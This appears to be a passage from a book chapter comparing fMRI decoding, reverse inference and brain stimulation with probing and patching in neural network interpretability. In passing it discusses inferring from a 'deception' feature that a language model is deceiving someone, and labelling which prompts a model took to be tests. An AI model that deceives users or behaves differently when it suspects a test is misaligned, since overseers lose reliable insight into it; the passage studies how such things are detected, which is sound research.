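The monkey studies of binocular rivalry recorded from single neurons, which requires surgery. Most research on the healthy human brain uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the blood. Well before anyone probed a large language model, fMRI researchers faced the problem that decoding information from the brain doesn't show that the brain uses it. They also had far less control over the brain than researchers have over a language model.

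### What functional imaging measures

When neurons in a small region of the brain become more active, more blood flows there over the next few seconds, bringing extra oxygen. Oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood, so a scanner can detect the change. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue typically 2 or 3 millimetres across, and measures one number for each voxel every second or two. Each voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons.

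In a transformer, the next layer receives the same vector h that a probe reads. In neuroimaging, a list of voxel values looks like an activation vector and researchers analyse it with many of the same tools, but no neuron receives a voxel's value as its input. A scan can therefore miss a difference that other neurons could respond to. For example, if one group of neurons in a voxel fires for faces and another fires equally strongly for houses, the voxel may look the same in both cases. A scan can also show differences that have no effect on other neurons.

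### Reverse inference

Suppose a scan shows activity in a certain region, and a researcher concludes that the person was in pain. Concluding from observed brain activity that a particular mental process took place is called reverse inference. In an influential paper from 2006, Russell Poldrack analysed it with Bayes' rule. If C is the mental process and A is the activation, then

P(C|A) = P(A|C)P(C) / [P(A|C)P(C) + P(A|not C)P(not C)].

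Suppose the process is as likely as not before the scan, so P(C) = 0.5. If the region is active in 80% of cases with the process and 40% of cases without it, then

P(C|A) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

An ordinary imaging experiment gives people a task and records which regions respond. This estimates the 80%, which is how often the region is active when the process occurs. The conclusion depends just as much on the 40%, which is how often the region is active without the process. If that rate were only 10%, the probability that the process occurred would rise to 0.89, and if it were 80%, the scan would provide no evidence. The probability also depends on the prior. With P(C) = 0.1 and the original rates, it is only 0.18.

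Poldrack estimated from a database of published results that Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with language, was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. Activation therefore raised the probability of a language process from 0.5 to about 0.69.

The same rule applies when a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" becomes active and a researcher concludes that the model is deceiving someone. The texts that activate the feature most strongly don't show how often it is active when there is no deception. That rate is easier to estimate for a model than for a brain, since a researcher can run the model on millions of texts. But the researcher also needs labels for which cases involve the model deceiving someone, and these are as hard to get as labels for test awareness.

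In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf distinguishes predictive from functional reverse inference. In predictive reverse inference, brain activity only has to be a reliable sign of a mental process, as a fever is a sign of infection. In functional reverse inference, the activity has to carry out the process. Weiskopf argues that many imaging studies make functional claims with evidence that supports only predictive ones. He mentions a study that decoded reinforcement, the processing of reward and punishment, from 30% of all voxels, in nearly every major part of the brain. Such widespread decoding may be useful for prediction, but it is a poor guide to which regions process reinforcement.

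### The dead salmon

Both kinds of reverse inference require that the activity be real. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they tested each voxel separately, without correcting for the number of tests, a few voxels appeared to respond to the photographs. None did when they applied a standard correction.

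The scanner's signal fluctuates at random, so some voxels will match the timing of the photographs by chance. If a researcher tests 8,000 voxels and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in a thousand, about 8 will pass even in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from the salmon experiment and uses randomised networks to look for similar mistakes.

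A neural network's activations don't contain the random noise found in brain scans, but researchers still estimate their relation to a concept from a limited sample of inputs. At a significance threshold of 0.001, testing all 16,384 features of Tiwari and colleagues' autoencoder for a link to some concept would produce about 16 false positives. Correcting for multiple comparisons addresses these chance results, but it doesn't identify real correlations that the system doesn't use.

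### The decoder's dictum

Researchers used to average the activity over a whole brain region. Since the early 2000s, many have trained classifiers on the pattern across its voxels, a method called pattern decoding or multivariate pattern analysis. For example, they scan people looking at stripes in one of two orientations and train a linear classifier to tell the orientations apart. The classifier is a linear probe with voxels in place of activations. It can detect information that is lost in averaging. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues decoded information about faces from the visual cortex even after excluding the fusiform face area, which other researchers regarded as a specialised module for faces.

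In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine what they call the decoder's dictum, an inference that researchers often draw from such results. It holds that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. By "represents" they mean that the pattern carries the information and plays a role in the system because of it, which is close to Level 3 in Baker and colleagues' scheme. They find the dictum stated or implied in experiments and reviews, some of them by researchers who helped develop the method.

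The dictum has a plausible rationale. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other neurons must be able to extract it, and a neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear classifier therefore seems a fair substitute for the neurons that read the pattern. Supporters already reject nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they find any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes anything similar.

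The main example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex, because neuroscientists already know a lot about it. Its neurons respond to lines of particular orientations, and neurons with similar preferences lie together in columns. Linear classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of V1, but a typical voxel is too coarse to capture the pattern of columns. Ritchie and colleagues list three competing explanations for why decoding works anyway:

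- Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more of some columns than of others.
- Preferences for orientation may vary gradually across V1's map of the visual field.
- The edges of the striped image may produce their own pattern of activity.

V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum's conclusion is correct in this case. But the classifier may succeed because of something other than the code the brain uses.

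Comparing how accurately motion can be decoded from different brain areas can identify the wrong area as specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+, the specialised area, respond to a particular direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Other researchers later traced such differences to a bias in the overall response to certain directions, which they found in V1 and neighbouring areas but not in V5/MT+.

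Failed decoding can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in parts of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the front parts, the neurons strongly represented whose face the monkey was seeing, but classifiers could not decode this from the scans.

A classifier's weights are no more reliable as a guide to where the information is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain this with two voxels. Let s be the signal that depends on the stimulus and n be noise that affects both voxels:

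voxel 1 = s + n,  voxel 2 = n.

The best decoder computes voxel 1 − voxel 2 = s. Its weights are 1 for voxel 1 and −1 for voxel 2, although voxel 2 contains no information about the stimulus. A map of the weights would make both voxels look equally important.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that decoding can show whether a region contains certain information in a certain format. This counts for or against theories of what the region does, but only weakly constrains theories of how the region does it. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue that successful decoding shows that a pattern is informative to an experimenter, but to support a claim about the brain, the pattern must also be informative to the rest of the cortex.

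### Linking patterns to behaviour

Comparing brain patterns on correct and incorrect trials can help show whether the brain uses the information that researchers decode from them. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people while they judged the shapes of objects. The researchers could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects. The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones in the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the early areas. They conclude that the brain reads out only some of these patterns during the task.

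This reasoning has the same weakness as the reasoning in the invented error trial about Anna. A lapse of attention could weaken the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex and separately cause a mistake. Ritchie and colleagues accept that such results are valuable but don't think they justify claims about what a pattern represents. A region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses but is in a format that later neurons can't use.

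They therefore propose that researchers test a psychological model of how the patterns produce behaviour, with predictions based on the structure of the patterns and not only on whether a classifier can separate them. In one version, researchers ask people how similar various objects are, then check whether objects judged similar produce similar patterns of activity. Sha and colleagues did this with animals and inanimate objects. In the brain regions where activity matched people's judgements, the patterns varied mainly along a gradual scale of animacy rather than forming two separate groups. A classifier trained on the labels "animate" and "inanimate" could have succeeded in those regions without revealing the scale.

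Another version uses reaction times. A linear classifier draws a boundary between two categories in the space of voxel values. If the brain decides from the same pattern in a similar way, objects far from the boundary should be easier to classify, so people should respond to them faster than to objects near it.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) tested this prediction throughout the visual system in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They used scans of 15 people looking at 92 objects and 15 people looking at 118 others, all while doing an unrelated task. For each pair of categories, 50 other people sorted the pictures online as fast as they could. At every voxel, the researchers trained a classifier on that voxel and its neighbours. They checked whether the classifier could decode the category and whether distance from its boundary predicted the reaction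 times.

| Categories | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, 92 objects | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, 118 objects | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

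For animate objects, the prediction held most often in the later areas of the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system most involved in recognising objects. Animacy could also be decoded from prefrontal areas in the second set of scans, but there was no evidence that distance predicted reaction time there.

The zeros for inanimate objects also raise doubt about whether the brain chooses between two categories as the classifier does. People may look for evidence that an object is animate and answer "inanimate" only when they don't find enough. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something similar in language models, which mostly marked plural nouns and treated singular as the default. This explanation fits faces and bodies less well, since "body" is a category of its own, although people may have treated the task as "face or not face".

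Grootswagers and colleagues warn against concluding that the other voxels are irrelevant. The brain may use them in a different task, or its decision process may differ from the one in the model. The counts also depend on a threshold for statistical significance, so some voxels may have fallen short of it only because the data were noisy.

A positive result has limits too. The test that Ritchie and colleagues designed works well for ruling out information in an unusable format, but it doesn't rule out a copy that the brain doesn't use. Distance in V4, an intermediate visual area, also predicted reaction times. Grootswagers and colleagues suggest that the brain may make its decision partly from V4, or that V4 may only pass its pattern on to later areas, which preserve its structure. In the second case, V4 would pass the test even though the brain didn't base its decision directly on V4. They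 say that only a causal experiment could settle whether the brain uses the information.

### Stimulation, silencing and lesions

Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes implanted on or in their brains before surgery, which lets researchers stimulate a region while the patient is awake. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) did this with one patient in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*. Imaging and electrode recordings identified the same sites as responding selectively to faces. When the researchers stimulated those sites, the faces of people in the room appeared to the patient to change shape, while other objects looked the same. Faces looked normal when the researchers only pretended to stimulate the sites, and when they stimulated nearby sites that didn't respond selectively to faces.

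Stimulation can also test whether the brain uses the additional information that decoders find. Classifiers can often decode properties of other objects from a region that responds most strongly to faces. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) tested this by stimulating such a region while a patient looked at various objects. The patient saw an illusory face on whatever he was looking at, but reported no change in the object itself. This suggests that, at least in this patient, the region's causal role is much narrower than the range of information classifiers can decode from it.

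These experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation, but their interventions are crude. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020), a later study of 52 sites in the fusiform area, patients reported distorted faces only during real stimulation, and at just some of the 24 face-selective sites. The paper calls this part of its report anecdotal because the researchers had little time and limited equipment. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom stimulating any of four face-selective regions reduced face-selective responses in distant regions, including some in the other half of the brain. A distorted face could therefore result from a change far from the electrode.

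In animals, researchers can silence a brain region temporarily or destroy it, and the two methods can give opposite answers about whether a behavior depends on that region. Hu and colleagues' zebra finch example comes from a 2015 study by Otchy and colleagues. The finches' song recovered within days of a permanent lesion to a region called Nif, but did not recover while Nif was suddenly silenced. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. Otchy and colleagues found that the sudden loss of those signals disrupted HVC itself, and that HVC's activity returned to normal as the song recovered. They also found that temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats disrupted learned movements that recover after permanent lesions.

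The silencing result alone would suggest that the bird needs Nif to produce its song. The lesion result suggests that HVC can work without Nif once it has adjusted to the loss. Neither method is always right, because recovery after a lesion could also mean that another region has taken over the damaged region's function.

### What full access changes

A researcher with access to a network's activations and weights avoids many of these difficulties, because they can record the activation of every unit in every layer directly and without measurement noise. Researchers disputed how orientation decoding works in V1 because they could not observe the neural activity underlying the voxel values. If a probe decoded orientation from a vision model, researchers could remove each suspected source of information from the images or the activations and test whether the probe still worked.

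Researchers can also set any state in a neural network to an exact value and run the same input again. An electrode can stimulate a brain region, but it can't replace the activity evoked by one face with the activity evoked by another, as patching can in a network. A person changes between two viewings of the same picture, whereas a language model with fixed weights starts from the same state each time. Researchers can therefore ask what would have happened in a single case if a state had been different, which is a counterfactual question, the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

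Exact control would have made the finch puzzle much easier to solve. In a network, a researcher could silence the counterpart of Nif while holding the counterpart of HVC at its normal values, and so separate Nif's direct effect on the output from the disruption of HVC. Ablating part of a network resembles sudden silencing more than a permanent lesion, because the remaining weights don't adjust. Self-repair happens within a single run, not over days. To imitate recovery from a lesion, a researcher would have to train the damaged network further, and the network might then learn a new method, as a brain might reorganise itself.

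Brain science has no close counterpart to a randomised copy of a network. Researchers can shuffle the labels of brain scans to see how well a classifier would do by chance, but they can't scan a second brain with the same anatomy and random connections to see how much of the result comes from the stimuli and the architecture. They also can't raise the same animal again from a different starting point, whereas anyone with enough computing power can retrain a network from another random seed and check which findings recur.

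Finally, a network's weights are known, whereas an fMRI scan doesn't measure the strengths of the connections between neurons. Although the two toy networks have identical activations, anyone can see which input each one uses by reading its output weights. This advantage is smaller in a large model, because a concept may affect the output through thousands of units and many layers.

### What stays the same

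*Ghosts in machine learning for cognitive neuroscience* (Carlson, Goddard and colleagues, 2018) describes three problems in decoding research. It is hard to tell what information a classifier uses, whether a method's assumptions fit the brain, and whether decodable information is also represented and used. Noise-free recordings do not solve any of these problems by themselves.

The example with two voxels shows why. It still works if we replace the noise with a second concept. Let c and d be independent concepts, each +1 or −1, and let

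h₁ = c + d,  h₂ = d,  y = 2·h₂.

A linear probe with w = (1, −1) decodes c perfectly, although the output y depends only on d. Half of the probe's weight is on h₂, which contains no information about c. If a researcher steers the network by adding w to the activations, h₂ falls by 1 and the output falls by 2. The researcher might conclude that the network uses c, when the output fell because the edit changed d.

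The difference between the average activations for c = +1 and c = −1 is (2, 0). Adding this vector leaves y unchanged, so this method gives the right answer here. (It failed in the earlier TCAV example, where the two concepts were correlated.) This may help explain why Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression probes classified statements about as well as the difference between averages but had less effect on the model's answers when used for steering.

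Confounded labels are as much of a problem for networks as for brains. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It could succeed even with signals from the retina, because any two pictures differ in their pixels. Adding more pictures doesn't help if the decoder is trained and tested on the same ones, so researchers need to test it on new cats and dogs. Even if it passes, it may be relying on the shape of the ears. A probe on a vision model needs the same tests.

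Stimulation and patching also both leave open what a state represents. Parvizi and colleagues' results show that the stimulated tissue affects how faces look, but they don't show whether it represents the shape of a face, the arrangement of its parts or whose face it is. The same doubt arose about edits along a truth direction. In both systems, a researcher has to find cases where the rival interpretations predict different results.

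Both brains and neural networks can also be redundant. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region that mice use to plan movements, which exists in both halves of the brain. During a delay before the mouse moved, neurons on both sides carried signals that predicted the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Evidently, each side could preserve the plan and restore it in the other. A researcher who silenced only one side might have concluded that the plan didn't depend on this region, just as someone who removed one unit of the earlier max network would have found no effect.

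### Where brain science is better placed

Neuroscientists knew that something was wrong when they decoded motion better from V1 than from V5/MT+, because other researchers had recorded from neurons in both areas and knew which ones responded to motion. In the macaque face areas, recordings from single neurons showed that the classifiers' failure was a false negative. A language model's layers have no established functions of this kind. If a probe for truth is more accurate at layer 12 than at layer 20, usually no evidence from outside interpretability research could show that the comparison is misleading.

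Different kinds of evidence in brain science tend to have different weaknesses. In the study by Parvizi and colleagues, fMRI measured blood oxygenation, electrodes measured electrical activity and stimulation changed that activity, and all three identified the same sites. Spreading current could explain the effect of stimulation, but not why those sites responded to faces in the scanner. In neural networks, probes, attribution scores and learned interventions all start from the same activations, and researchers often use probes to check the interventions. If the probes fail to distinguish two concepts, several apparently separate results may share the same error.

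Brain regions such as V1 are in roughly the same place in everyone and have counterparts in monkeys, so researchers can also combine human scans with recordings and lesions in animals. Units in separately trained networks don't line up like this. Hu and colleagues report that individual sparse autoencoder features can differ between training runs, although the subspaces they occupy together may be more stable. They also cite work in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though different components carried it out.

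The solution that Ritchie and colleagues propose relies on a century of research into human judgement and reaction times. A language model has no direct counterpart to reaction time, because it uses the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the choice. A researcher could instead measure how strongly the model prefers one answer over another and check whether that preference grows with distance from a probe's boundary. But there is much less theory about how that preference should behave.

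Behavioural tests designed for people may measure something else in a model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) discusses a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Passing requires recognising that the character will wrongly expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed, but Ullman found that it made mistakes when the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later traced many such errors to a failure to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag, and found that models often succeeded when the text stated this. A researcher who probed the model for the character's belief and compared the results with its answers would need to know whether the model had failed to infer what the character could see or what the character believed.

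### A difference in kind?

There is a good argument that full access to a network makes the inference different in kind. A claim based on imaging always relies on an assumption about how blood flow relates to the signals that neurons exchange, and nobody can fully check that assumption in a living person. Stimulating the brain avoids this measurement problem, but the experimenter doesn't know exactly which neurons the current has changed. A researcher who edits a network knows exactly which numbers changed and can compute every consequence, so they can check directly whether the output depends on those numbers for that input and that change.

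The counterargument is that people want to make claims about concepts. Someone who changes 200 values in a network and sees a different verb has observed the effect of changing those values. To say that the model used grammatical number, they have to show that the edit changed grammatical number and nothing else. Showing this depends on probes, labelled examples and controls, much as it does in neuroscience. Hu and colleagues therefore describe neuroscience and interpretability as facing the same bottlenecks in inferring mechanisms.

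Suppose neuroscientists could record every neuron in a mouse, set each one to any value and return the animal to exactly the same state before every trial. They could then observe what happens when a group of neurons changes instead of inferring it, which is a difference in kind. They would still have to infer what the group represents. Full access would make that inference easier to test, often much easier, but wouldn't change its form. This difference between brains and networks comes from the available instruments, so it isn't permanent.

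Keller and Eisenmann use three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr to describe what is missing: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a language model, we know the training objective, we know the hardware completely, and we can write the calculation as a series of matrix multiplications. But we often don't know what procedure the model follows to reach a particular answer, because training adjusts billions of weights without recording what any of them are for.

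Researchers with access to a model's weights still need hypotheses to test, inputs to try, and labels, such as which prompts the model really took to be tests. Even with complete access to a small network, several explanations may fit, as Méloux and colleagues found when they listed every candidate.

Many researchers don't have access to a model's internals. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat their introspection test on the Claude model because its developer doesn't publish the weights. Someone limited to a model's public interface can study its behaviour but can't probe or edit its activations, and in that respect has less to work with than a neuroscientist with a scanner.
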